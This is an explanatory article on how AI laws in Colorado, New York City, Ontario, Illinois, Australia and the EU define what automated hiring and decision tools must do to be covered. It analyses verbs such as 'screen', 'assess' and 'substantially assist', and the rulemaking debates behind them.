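# How AI laws define screening, assessing, recommending and deciding

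## What these laws regulate and why the verbs matter

Organizations now use software in many decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a university place. Laws regulating this use have multiplied since 2020. New York City enacted one on hiring and promotion tools in December 2021, the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and Colorado's governor signed a law on automated decisions in May 2026.

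Many of these laws apply only when a system does something that the text names with a functional verb, such as "screen", "assess", "recommend", "assist" or "decide". Legislatures often leave these verbs undefined, or define them differently from one place to the next, so the same hiring tool can be covered in one city but not in another. Most of the effort in working out whether a law covers a tool therefore goes into interpreting the verb.

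### Duties attach to a use

Colorado's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, has a typical structure. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates "covered ADMT", meaning automated decision-making technology that an organisation uses "to materially influence a consequential decision", such as one about a person's access to work, housing, credit or education. This definition does not depend on how capable a model is or how its maker trained it. The statute replaced an earlier one about "AI systems", and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the new term also covers software less sophisticated than modern AI. The law could therefore cover a simple points-scoring program that ranks job applicants but not an advanced language model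 that drafts an office newsletter.

Whether these laws apply depends on the task an organisation chooses to use AI for. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, points out that every AI system that makes decisions does so because an organisation chose to use AI for that task.

These laws can impose duties on the provider (Colorado's word is "developer"), which builds or sells the system, and on the deployer, which uses it. In hiring, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer an employer. The split is less clear when the deployer does some of the building. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) describes a company that takes a freely available language model, runs it in a loop so that it can act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. The company has made an AI agent,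 a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little or no human approval of each one. The company is the deployer, but it also made the choices that determine what the system can do.

The duties themselves come in a handful of kinds:

- Notice: New York City employers must tell candidates that they use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT).
- Bias audit: the same employers may not use the tool without a recent audit, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).
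- Explanation: under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can obtain information complete enough to check an automated decision's accuracy, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports from a ruling of the EU's highest court.
- Human review: a person turned down by a machine can ask a human to reconsider; *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of an insurance applicant who telephones the insurer.
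- Documentation: Colorado developers must tell deployers such things as the system's intended uses, according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*.
- Conformity assessment: under the EU AI Act, a check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before it goes on the market, which for some products an outside body must carry out.

If a law's verb does not describe what a tool does, the duties that depend on that verb do not apply. The employer is still answerable under ordinary discrimination law, which does not depend on any of these verbs.

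### The three parts of a coverage definition

A coverage definition is the passage of a law that fixes which systems it applies to. Most such passages are easier to read once the reader has taken them apart into an activity, an output and a threshold of influence. Here is an invented clause:

> An employer must notify applicants before using a system that screens them and issues a score or recommendation that materially influences the decision about whom to interview.

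The clause specifies an activity ("screens"), the system's output ("a score or a recommendation"), and a threshold for how strongly that output must influence a decision ("materially influences"). It also specifies which decision counts.

Suppose a résumé program gives each applicant a mark out of 100, and a recruiter looks at the marks, reads résumés and picks ten people to interview. The program sorts applicants by suitability, which most readers would call screening, and its marks are scores. Whether the marks materially influence the choice depends on how the recruiter uses them. They plainly do if the recruiter reads only the twenty résumés with the highest marks, but perhaps not if the recruiter reads every résumé before glancing at the marks.

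Small changes to the clause's wording can change whether it covers the program. If the clause said "is the sole basis for" instead of "materially influences", the recruiter's own reading would take the program outside it. If it said "assists", even the glance might be enough to bring the program in. A program that only transcribes interviews would stay outside the clause even if the recruiter decided from the transcript alone, because it issues neither a score nor a recommendation. The clause covers only systems that meet every part of it, so a vendor or employer can avoid the duty by defeating any one part.

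The parts also require different evidence. The provider's documents will usually show the activity and the output, but influence depends on what the recruiter does with the output, which the provider may never see.

These laws differ in the outputs they list and the thresholds they set. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) lists three elements of an AEDT: a technique such as machine learning, an employment decision or screening, and a threshold that the tool "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists the outputs Colorado covers as "predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings, scores, or other information". Technology counts as ADMT in Colorado if its output serves to "make, guide, or assist" a decision. Most ADMT escapes the law's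 duties, however, because they apply only if the output also materially influences the decision. "Assist" is therefore easy to satisfy in Colorado, whereas "substantially assist or replace" is the hardest of New York's three elements to meet. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions lists no outputs and sets a very high threshold, since it applies only to a decision "based solely on automated processing". *The European Union general data protection regulation* observes that much real automated decision-making supplements human judgment and so appears to escape the rule. Ontario's rule on job postings uses the verbs "screen", "assess" and "select" and sets no threshold.

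### Ambiguity and vagueness

Lawyers often use "ambiguous" for any unclear text, but a coverage definition can be unclear in two quite different ways, and the remedies differ.

"Select" is ambiguous because it can mean picking people for a shortlist or choosing the person who gets the job. A tool that draws up shortlists selects applicants only in the first sense. In HR Insider's *Working For Workers Four*, Sam Ip, Steven Dickie and Melanie Sauve, lawyers at the Canadian firm Osler, raise a related doubt about whether "select" covers software that supports a hiring decision when a human makes the final choice.

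Sentence structure can also create ambiguity. In the invented clause above, "that materially influences" might qualify only "a recommendation", in which case any score would trigger the duty to notify, or it might qualify both nouns. Each word keeps its ordinary meaning on either reading. In *Ambiguity in Law*, the American lexicographer Bryan Garner calls this syntactic ambiguity, as distinct from the lexical ambiguity found in "select".

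According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, philosophers widely agree that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. "Materially" has plenty. Suppose an employer's final mark for each applicant is 40 per cent software score and 60 per cent interview. Most people would say that the software materially influences the result, and nobody would say that it stopped doing so if its share fell to 39 per cent. But repeated small cuts would eventually reduce the share to a fraction of one per cent, where "materially" looks plainly false, and no single cut seems to have made the difference. This is the sorites, or heap, paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* illustrates with a car tyre that loses its tread one molecule at a time.

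A legislature can fix an ambiguous word by stating which of its ordinary senses it means. To fix a vague word, it has to go further and add a cut-off that ordinary usage does not contain, which is hard to do. Colorado's statute, for example, explains "materially influence" by reference to a "non-de minimis factor", meaning one that is not too small for the law to count. Goodwin thinks this probably sets a lower bar than the "substantial factor" of the earlier act. But "too small to count" is also vague, so there are still borderline cases, though at lower levels of influence.

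Drafters consider ambiguity worse than vagueness. Garner treats ambiguity as a disease of legal drafting, but he finds vague words such as "reasonable", "prompt" and "substantial" often useful because they give a text breadth.

### What legislators gain and lose by leaving a term open

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of why general words in rules don't settle every case. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that, for Hart, such a rule has a core of clear applications, such as ordinary cars, and around it a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. He called this feature of language open texture and thought it an advantage on the whole, because it lets people apply a rule sensibly to cases its makers did not foresee. Judges have to use discretion in the uncertain cases.

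A program that deletes every application lacking a required licence clearly "screens" applications. The term is harder to apply to a program that keeps every application but sorts them for a recruiter who reads only the first thirty.

Hart's American opponent Lon Fuller doubted that words alone could fix even the core of a rule's meaning. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck as a war memorial in a park that bans vehicles. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but we can't tell whether the rule excludes it without knowing what the rule is for. Similarly, a program that rejects résumé files too damaged to open literally screens applications, but a legislature worried about biased algorithms is unlikely to have had it in mind. Purpose can also widen a word. If a notice duty is meant to tell applicants when software has affected their chances, it should cover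 the sorted pile too.

Courts do reason this way, and they disagree. In an English case of 1951, which *Law and Language* discusses at length, Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it down a road behind a tractor. The law forbade using a "vehicle" on the road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted Burr, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was a vehicle for the purposes of that Act, which was meant partly to protect road surfaces. The magistrates probably gave more weight to the principle that penalties need clear words, and the appeal court to the aim of the statute. The law before the appeal may not have required either result. Burr could not have known beforehand how the courts would rule, and an employer with a sorting program is in much the same position until a regulator or a court rules on the verb.

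In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow treats the choice between rules and standards as a question of cost. A rule, such as a speed limit, has its content fixed in advance. A standard, such as a ban on careless driving, gets its content when someone applies it to conduct that has already happened. Rules typically cost more to write, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator afterwards. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply work out what it requires.

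"Materially influence" is a standard, not a rule. A rule might apply the duty when a software score makes up more than a fifth of an applicant's total mark. To write that rule, the legislature would have to find out how hiring tools weigh their scores and then defend the number. Vendors could avoid the duty by setting the weight at 19 per cent, and the rule would not cover a recruiter who never computes a total. A standard avoids these problems, but every employer with a borderline tool has to pay for its own legal analysis, so the total cost grows with the number of employers. Some will skip the analysis. The three Osler lawyers expected many Ontario employers to put one stock disclosure line in every job advertisement, which would leave applicants unable to tell a keyword filter from a system that predicts their success in the job.

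*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) notes that open wording also makes a law easier to pass, because each drafter can vote for a preferred reading. Agencies can then refine the terms through rulemaking. The paper offers some evidence that refinement works. A panel of language models judged whether chatbot responses complied with written principles across 5,000 scenarios, and the panel disagreed less after the ambiguous principles were revised. This result applies to courts and employers only by analogy, because the judges were models and the principles governed chatbots.

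### The OECD definition and its limits

Many of these laws first require that a system count as AI, and they often borrow their definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its members approved the current version in November 2023, and an explanatory memorandum, OECD (2024), followed in March 2024. The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce an output, and it gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples. The output must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

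Other lawmakers quickly adopted similar wording. Osmond and Jego show that Article 3 of the EU AI Act closely matches it, down to the "explicit or implicit" objectives. Ontario's regulation repeats it almost word for word. Colorado's 2026 law uses a different test, which requires only that a technology process personal data and use computation to generate output.

The OECD wrote its definition to set the scope of a recommendation to governments, and it works reasonably well as an initial test of whether a product is an AI system. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how to guide practitioners through the EU AI Act, uses it that way. Its questionnaire applies this test early and only later covers the use cases that make a system high-risk.

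The definition lists kinds of output, but it doesn't determine which kind a system produces in a particular process. Suppose a résumé program gives an applicant a score of 62. The score is a prediction if it estimates how well the applicant would perform. If the program adds "interview" below the score, the output becomes a recommendation. If the employer has set the program to reject everyone below 65, the score becomes a decision, even though the model hasn't changed. The definition lists all of these together and gives them equal weight. It also requires only that outputs *can* influence an environment, whereas a threshold of influence concerns what they actually influenced.

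The word "decision" is ambiguous. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses it for any output of an algorithm, as people in computing often do. In that sense, a spam filter makes thousands of decisions a day. Under a statute like Colorado's, "decision" means the decision about the applicant, and the software's output is at most a factor in it.

AI agents are even harder to fit into the OECD's list of examples, which does not mention actions. Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted binding legal definition of agentic AI, so the law treats agents like any other AI system. But an agent in a hiring department may read the résumés, write to some applicants, book their interviews and close the files of the rest. A lawyer could call each of these actions a decision, or could say that the employer made the only decision when it set the agent's goal.

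## Is the tool doing a listed activity? Ontario, Illinois and Australia

Some AI laws impose a duty whenever an employer uses AI for a listed activity, however little the output affects the final decision. Ontario's rule on job advertisements is the clearest example, and it requires only a one-line disclosure.

### Ontario's text and its exceptions

The rule comes from the Working for Workers Four Act, which became law in March 2024 and added a part on job postings to Ontario's Employment Standards Act. Carters' *Employment Update* (2024), a law firm's bulletin, reproduces section 8.4(1), which requires every employer who publicly advertises a job to disclose in the posting if they use "artificial intelligence to screen, assess or select applicants for the position". The duty took effect on 1 January 2026. The labour ministry called it a first for Canada in a notice reprinted in the Brockville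 Chamber's *New requirements for publicly advertised job postings*.

The Act left the definition of "artificial intelligence" to a regulation. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 476/24* (2024) follows the OECD's wording with a small change. The OECD describes a system that infers "how to generate" outputs, which suggests software that works out its own method. Ontario's regulation describes a system that infers "in order to generate" outputs, so on a literal reading any inference used to produce the output is enough.

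The regulation exempts employers with fewer than 25 employees on the day they post the job. According to the Ontario government's guide, *Requirements related to publicly advertised job postings*, part-time and casual workers each count as one employee, so an owner of three sandwich shops with twelve workers each has to comply. The rules do not cover jobs open only to existing staff, general "we are hiring" signs, work done outside Ontario, or the provincial government and its agencies. An employer that recruits through an agency is still responsible for the statement, so it has to find out what software the agency uses.

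No exemption depends on the kind of AI or on how the employer uses it. The Act allows the government to create exceptions to the AI rule, but Anderson (2025), in *Changes To Ontario Job Posting Requirements*, found none in the regulations, and the government had not amended the job-posting regulation by November 2026. The government chose not to make an exception to the AI rule, though it did make one to the duty to state the pay, for jobs paying more than $200,000 a year. An employer filling such a job may leave out the salary but must still disclose the AI. When the ministry consulted on possible exceptions, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario opposed them all, partly because people in need of a job have little bargaining power (*Consultation on Job Postings Rules in the Employment Standards Act, 2000*, 2024).

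Breaking the rule is an offence. A court can fine a corporation up to $100,000 on a first conviction and up to $500,000 on a third.

### What the three verbs mean

Neither the Act nor the regulation defines "screen", "assess" or "select". Three days before the rule took effect, Anderson, a lawyer, offered employers advice "in the absence of detailed guidance". The ministry's guide now has a chapter on job postings that defines AI, compensation and interview, but it still doesn't define the three verbs.

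The regulation indirectly explains "screen", "assess" and "select" through its definition of an interview. The Government of Ontario had to define an interview because a separate rule requires employers to tell everyone they interview, within 45 days, whether they have made a hiring decision. The definition covers a meeting with questions and answers "to assess the applicant's suitability" and excludes "preliminary screening before the selection of applicants for such a meeting". According to the Government of Ontario's guide, preliminary screening filters the pool of applicants, for example through a phone call to confirm that someone meets the minimum qualifications. Employers use the later interview to judge how well the person suits the job.

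If the words mean the same in the AI rule, to screen is to filter applicants, to assess is to judge their suitability, and to select is to choose who goes forward, including who gets an interview. That would resolve the doubt about whether "select" includes shortlisting. A court might not accept this argument, because the definition serves a different duty and the ministry wrote it after the legislature had chosen the verbs.

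The guide also describes screening inconsistently, first as a filter that arrives at the "most qualified" candidates and then as a check for minimum qualifications. A program that ranks 400 applicants and passes on the top thirty does the first but not the second. This hardly matters for the AI rule, because the Act joins the three verbs with "or" and a ranking program assesses applicants even if it doesn't screen them. Coverage depends on whether a tool does at least one of the three activities, not on which one.

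Ontario's wording doesn't make clear how much the AI itself must do. In "uses artificial intelligence to screen", the employer does the screening and AI is the instrument. If a recruiter judges candidates by reading transcripts made by speech-recognition software, the recruiter is using AI to assess applicants, so on a broad reading the employer must disclose it. But that reading would also cover a video interview in which AI removed the background noise. On a narrower reading, the software itself must do some of the sorting or judging. The narrower reading seems better, since a job seeker who reads "we use AI to assess applicants" will suppose that a machine is evaluating them. No Ontario authority has endorsed either reading.

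### Five doubtful tools

A keyword filter that rejects every résumé without the phrase "forklift licence" clearly screens applicants, so the question is whether it is AI. It applies a rule that a person wrote, which most people would not call inference, although it loosely infers from a missing phrase that the applicant has no licence. The ministry's guide favours a broad reading, describing the definition as covering systems "ranging from simple to complex", but leaves each system to be judged on its own facts. An exact-match filter probably falls outside the definition, while one that learned from past hires which phrases to look for, or that recognises "lift truck certificate" as the same thing, probably falls within it. The two can look identical to a recruiter, so the employer may have to ask the provider which kind it bought.

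Résumé summaries pose the opposite problem. A language model that condenses each résumé into five lines is clearly AI, but whether it is doing a listed activity depends on what the summary contains. A summary that lists past employers and dates only restates the résumé, while one that ends with "strong match for the role" assesses the applicant. Most summaries fall somewhere between, because employers usually want the relevant experience brought out, and the model then has to judge what is relevant to the job. Leaving out an applicant's best experience can put them in much the same position as marking them down.

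Whether the rule covers a candidate sourcing tool depends on whether the people it assesses are applicants, not on the verb or the definition of AI. A sourcing tool searches professional profiles and suggests people whom the employer might invite to apply. It assesses them and may rank them, but the Act refers to "applicants for the position", and these people have not applied. The rule does cover the tool if its scores carry over into the applicant pool once they apply.

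Interview scheduling is an administrative task, and software that only offers applicants a choice of times and books a room does not evaluate them. Some scheduling chatbots also ask questions first, such as whether the applicant holds a licence or can work nights, and reject those who give the wrong answer. The guide's example of preliminary screening is the same process carried out by phone.

Whether an AI note-taker that transcribes an interview is covered may depend on whether the law is read widely or narrowly. On the narrow reading, it records the interview but does not assess the candidate. Many such products can also list strengths and concerns or rate the candidate against the job description, and an employer who uses that feature is using AI to assess. Coverage can therefore depend on a setting that the legal department may never have seen and that a recruiter can change during a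 hiring round, after the job has been posted.

### What one line tells an applicant

According to the Government of Ontario's guide, an employer need not describe the AI system or how it uses it. It is enough to state that AI "is used to screen, assess or select applicants". This wording repeats the statute's three verbs, joined by "or", so it is true if any one of them applies. A reader learns that AI does at least one of these things, but not which one, or whether a person ever looks at the résumés it ranked low. The guide also treats the contents of a linked web page as part of the posting, so an employer could apparently put the disclosure behind a link.

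Patricia Kosseim, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, made the objection before the bill passed, in a submission to the legislature titled *Schedule 2 of Bill 149, the Working for Workers Four Act, 2023* (2024). She argued that employers should have to explain the AI's outputs as well as disclose its use, and that applicants should be able to challenge those outputs. The bill offered no recourse against an unfair decision. It also covered only recruitment, though employers can use similar tools to evaluate staff and decide whom to dismiss. The Ontario Human Rights Commission was more favourable, calling the rule a "positive first step".

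There is a good case for this rule, though it is crude. An employer can usually answer a yes-or-no question about what its software does without measuring how far recruiters rely on it. It also can't avoid the rule by having a person approve each result, because the listed activities count no matter who makes the final choice. Under a law that applies only when a tool has enough influence on the decision, an employer might find it worthwhile to pay a token reviewer to stay below the threshold.

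Enforcement is also easier. The ministry accepts public reports that include a link to the posting or a copy, and employers have to keep every version of the posting for three years. An inspector can compare the posting with the employer's software without having to reconstruct how anyone reached a decision.

The undefined verbs are also tolerable because the duty is light. An employer unsure whether its résumé summaries count can easily add a sentence to the posting. As the Osler lawyers foresaw, the drawback is a stock line on every posting. Such a line can still be useful, for instance by prompting an applicant with a disability to ask for a different form of assessment. But the posting rule gives applicants no right to an answer, so the line's usefulness depends on other law, such as Ontario's Human Rights Code.

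### Illinois: "influences or facilitates"

Unlike Ontario, which lists activities, Illinois lists employment decisions. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, also in force since 1 January 2026, requires employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge and several other employment decisions. It also forbids uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect. The Act describes the AI's role only with the verb "use", which it does not define. Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* reports that the Act also does not specify the content or form of the notice.

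In May 2026, the Illinois Department of Human Rights tried to fill these gaps. Its *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026) defined "use" as any instance in which a system's output "influences or facilitates a covered employment decision". Facilitating a decision only means making it easier, so this threshold of influence is about as low as possible. Several cases that are doubtful in Ontario would be easy to settle under the proposal. It gave summarising résumés as an example of a purpose that an employer would state in its notice. Recruitment is itself a covered decision, so sourcing is included, and the draft also listed targeting job advertisements at particular groups. Scheduling remains arguable, because a calendar entry helps an interview happen but does little to help anyone decide.

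It is still unclear whether keyword filters are covered. The proposal listed "screening resumes for particular terms or patterns" among the uses that generally require notice, but it exempted ordinary databases and spreadsheets unless the employer used them to infer outputs that could influence a decision. An exact-match search in a database fits both the listed use and the exemption.

The draft's exemption was also grammatically ambiguous. It covered AI used for other business purposes, such as designing a job posting, and "not for the purpose of making, influencing, or facilitating" a covered decision "or in ways that are merely incidental to the employment decision". If the last phrase describes another exempt use, incidental uses need no notice. If "not" applies to that phrase too, even an incidental use takes the employer outside the exemption. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human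 Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), a law firm's update, read the definitions broadly, as covering AI whose output is incidental or supplementary to a human decision. Putting incidental uses in their own clause would make clear that they are exempt.

The notice would have told applicants far more than Ontario's line does. Employers would have had to give:

- the system's developer, and its product name and vendor if it had them
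- the decision that it influences or facilitates
- its purpose and the categories of personal data it processes
- the types of job it covers
- a person to contact with questions
- the right to request a reasonable accommodation, such as a different test for a disabled applicant

This would partly answer Kosseim's complaint, since an applicant could tell a program that summarises résumés from one that scores them. But the applicant still would not know how much a score counts.

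None of this is in force. On 2 June 2026 the department postponed the rulemaking, saying it needed to work with other state agencies, and gave no new date. The Act's duty still applies, so Illinois employers must notify people of a "use" that neither the Act nor any final rule defines. Seyfarth advised them to treat the withdrawn draft as a sign of where the department is heading.

### Australia: "substantially and directly related"

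Australia's duty takes effect on 10 December 2026, under 2024 amendments to the federal Privacy Act. It applies where an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do a thing "substantially and directly related" to making one. The program must use personal information about the individual, and the decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect that person's rights or interests. The organisation must describe in its privacy policy the kinds of personal information and decisions involved, and separate decisions that programs make alone from those they only contribute to.

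Australia's phrase "do a thing" is the least specific description of a tool's function in any of the three laws. The words "substantially and directly" limit the duty by requiring a close link between the program's task and the decision. Ranking applicants for a recruiter who is choosing whom to interview would very probably qualify. Booking the interviews probably would not, because the link to the choice is indirect. Transcribing them is harder to place, because the recruiter may rely directly on a transcript that contains no assessment of the applicant.

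Australia's duty applies to any computer program, so it doesn't matter whether the forklift filter makes inferences. An employer may therefore have to disclose the same filter in Sydney but not in Toronto. However, the Australian disclosure goes in a privacy policy, which is a worse place than a job advertisement to reach applicants and describes kinds of decision across the whole organisation rather than for a particular vacancy. An Australian employer must also consider whether turning down a job applicant significantly affects that person's rights or interests, a question that does not arise in Ontario. The Act's examples, which are not exhaustive, are decisions about legal benefits, contractual rights and access to significant services. Hiring is not among them, though refusing someone work seems at least as serious as some of them.

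## How much weight does the output carry? New York City's Local Law 144

An Ontario employer must disclose AI that screens applicants, no matter how little its output counts. New York City's Local Law 144 also applies to screening, but only when the output carries enough weight in the decision. It covers jobs based at least part-time at an office in the city, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies located there.

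Under Local Law 144, the employer must have a bias audit of the tool that is less than a year old and was done by an independent auditor. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the rate at which the tool selects that group by the rate for the most selected group. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, sets out the rules in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). In one example from the notice, a tool selects 52 per cent of white applicants and 44 per cent of Black applicants, which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. Local Law 144 does not require the employer to do anything further if a ratio is low.

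### Three tests for "substantially assist or replace"

The city council defined an AEDT as a computational process that issues "simplified output" used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", but did not explain how much help is substantial. The law excludes tools such as spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters, but only if they do not "support" a decision. A tool that supports a decision without substantially assisting it therefore fits neither the definition nor the exclusion, so it is unclear where the council meant to draw the line.

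The department's rules replaced the phrase with three tests. A tool meets the threshold if the employer does any one of these:

- relies solely on the simplified output and considers no other factor
- uses the output as one of a set of criteria and gives it more weight than any other criterion in the set
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision

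An employer that interviews everyone who scores above 70, and nobody else, meets the first test. If it also considers another real factor, it no longer meets that test, though the score may then meet the second.

The second test compares the output with each other criterion separately. The research institute Data & Society asked the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection whether a score with a weight of 49 per cent would be exempt, and whether a score of 20 per cent would be covered if eight other criteria had 10 per cent each. On the wording of the test, the 49 per cent score is exempt if a single interview has the other 51 per cent, while the 20 per cent score is covered. A score that ties with the highest-weighted other criterion is also exempt. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), in a comment on the department's first draft, noted that an employer could therefore use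 two tools with equal weight and neither would be an AEDT. If the employer used nothing else, software would make the whole decision without an audit. A court might treat the two scores as one output, but the rules refer to "a simplified output", in the singular.

The third test applies only when the output overrules an existing conclusion, so it does not cover a program that rejects applicants before anyone has considered them. It would apply, for example, if a manager chose someone after an interview and the company withdrew the offer because the software's score was below a minimum.

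### "Simplified output" and "screen"

Under the rules, a simplified output is a prediction or classification, which can be a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. The rules' examples include sorting résumés by keyword and ranking candidates by how well their cover letters match the job. The definition excludes software that only translates or transcribes. The NYCLU objected to this exclusion because transcription tools have known racial biases, and a biased transcript can be used as input to a scoring tool.

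Whether a tool is an AEDT depends on its technique as well as its output, because a computer must identify, at least in part, the inputs and the importance given to each. The forklift filter from the Ontario examples categorises résumés by keyword, which is a listed kind of output, but it is probably not an AEDT because a person chose the phrase and the filter gives it no learned weight. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, raised the same problem about a program that scores applicants by counting keyword matches between résumé and job description. Such a program can disadvantage people as much as one that learned its keywords.

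To "screen" is to determine whether a candidate, or an employee up for promotion, should be selected or advanced. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's June 2023 FAQ confirms that this can happen at any point in the process, and that the law does not cover scanning a résumé bank, contacting potential candidates or inviting applications. A candidate is someone who has applied for a specific position, so the law does not cover sourcing tools, as in Ontario. Someone who applied for last year's vacancy and whose résumé is still on file is not a candidate for this year's.

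### How the wording narrowed

The council's phrase was the broadest version. Most of the narrowing happened in the department's first draft, in September 2022, which already contained all three tests. Only the third test changed after that. It had covered using an output to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, and the second draft, in DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), deleted "or modify". Suppose a recruiter has ranked a candidate third, sees a low score and moves her to eighth. The score has modified the recruiter's conclusion but has probably not overruled it.

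The department said it changed the definition of an AEDT "to ensure it is focused". It attributed its revisions to comments from employers, employment agencies, law firms, developers and advocacy groups, but did not identify whose comments prompted this one. The same draft limited the definition of "screen", which had referred to whether "someone" should advance, to candidates and employees up for promotion.

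DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) shows a split mostly between business groups and other commenters. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the removal of "or modify". The US Chamber of Commerce went much further and asked DCWP to delete the second and third tests, so that the law would cover only tools whose output employers rely solely on. It also asked DCWP to exempt automated searches of résumés for skills or experience.

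On the other side, Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, asked the department to restore the words "or modify" and to drop the requirement that the output outweigh every other criterion. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, warned that employers could avoid the law by calling outputs recommendations, even if staff approved them automatically. It proposed covering any output that is "an important or significant factor" in the decision.

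The department accepted none of these proposals, and the three tests in the final rules of April 2023 match those in the second draft. A National Law Review article on the final rules still paraphrased the third test as "overrule or modify", so an employer relying on the article would think the law covers slightly more than it does.

The final rules did widen the definition of AI. The second draft had also required developers to refine the model through cross-validation or with training and testing data, which are ways of checking that a model works on cases it has not seen. Dropping this condition addressed part of the criticism from Data & Society and from auditors such as BABL AI, which had described how a vendor could design a simple algorithm to avoid the definition. But the final rules still required a computer to identify some of the inputs, a condition Data & Society had asked the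 department to remove or make optional. The institute argued that people usually choose the inputs to a résumé model because résumés are already so standardised.

### Tools that sort before a person decides

Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* makes the most important objection to the three tests, that they would probably leave most applicants scored by software unprotected. Employers mostly buy these tools to save time, and the software typically sorts and scores applicants before people make the final choice. A few large employers may automate the whole process, and Data & Society suggested Amazon's warehouses as an example. Elsewhere the score is rarely the sole or predominant factor in who gets the job. In the institute's view, the rules cover tools that replace human judgment and leave out those that only assist it, although the council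 had named both.

The objection is strongest if the relevant decision is the final hire. A score that cut 400 applicants to 50 carries no weight in a formula for choosing among the finalists, so anyone who looked only at that formula would miss it. But Local Law 144 defines an employment decision as screening, and under the rules a candidate is screened whenever someone determines whether they should advance. On this reading, each round is a separate decision. If nobody looked at the other 350 applicants, the employer relied solely on the score to reject them, and the first test covers the tool.

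The department seems to read the law this way. The final rules added a sentence, missing from the second draft, to an example about résumé screening. It explains that the employer needs an audit even though it uses the tool "only to screen at an early point in the application process". So the objection is too broad where it covers automatic cut-offs, at least when the employer applies them before a person looks at the applications.

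This argument is much more persuasive for tools that sort applicants without rejecting any. The payroll and HR company ADP (2026) sells a tool called Profile Relevance, which reviews applicants' résumés. ADP's guide for employers emphasises that employers can see all candidates and decide for themselves whom to pursue. ADP does not believe the tool is an AEDT when used as intended, though it advises employers to consult a lawyer.

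A recruiter with access to every résumé may not read them all. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year and said it needed data analytics to process them. If recruiters work down a ranked list and stop when they have enough good candidates, the ranking has determined the outcome for everyone below that point. The employer can still say that a person made each decision, and nobody will have recorded a decision about the applicants the recruiter never reached. The rules leave open whether the employer relied "solely" on the ranking for those people. TruEra, an AI company, had suggested settling such cases with a list of examples that would include any tool that cuts a large pile of résumés to a shorter list of top candidates.

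### The case for a test an employer can compute

Some vendors supported the tests for their certainty. In October 2022, ADP commented that it thought the tests limited the law to tools that are the primary factor in a decision and excluded supplementary uses of machine learning. An employer that combines scores in a formula can check the weights before hiring, and an inspector can check them afterwards. In Kaplow's terms, the department replaced a standard with something close to a rule.

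A high threshold also seems more reasonable when the duty is expensive. A yearly independent audit costs far more than adding a line to a job posting, as Ontario requires, and mandating one for every tool that might slightly influence a recruiter would be wasteful.

But the certainty depends on the employer having a formula. Credo AI, which worked with HR companies on compliance, observed that very few organisations measure how much a tool's output contributes to a human decision. TruEra described the usual case as a hiring manager who considers everything together without assigning weights. Applying the second test to that manager's decision requires estimating weights that nobody wrote down, which makes the test about as uncertain as the phrase it replaced.

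Data & Society proposed auditing every system that scores applicants, regardless of how much the employer means the score to count. That rule would be easier to apply than a weight test, because it is simpler to find out whether software issues a score than how far a recruiter relied on it. Certainty is therefore not a good reason to prefer a weight test. The better argument for the department's tests is that they spare employers the cost of auditing tools that matter little, but this holds only if the tests can identify those tools.

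### What the weights leave out

A score's stated weight can be a poor guide to its influence on the ranking. If an interview counts for 60 per cent of an applicant's mark and a software score for 40 per cent, the second test is not met. But if the interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 80, while the software scores run from 10 to 95, the software scores will largely determine the ranking.

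The result also depends on how the employer divides its criteria. If that same employer splits the interview into three criteria worth 20 per cent each, the software score becomes the heaviest criterion and the tool is an AEDT, even though the hiring process has not changed. To avoid the audit, an employer could merge its human criteria into one or ask the vendor to split a single score into several smaller ones.

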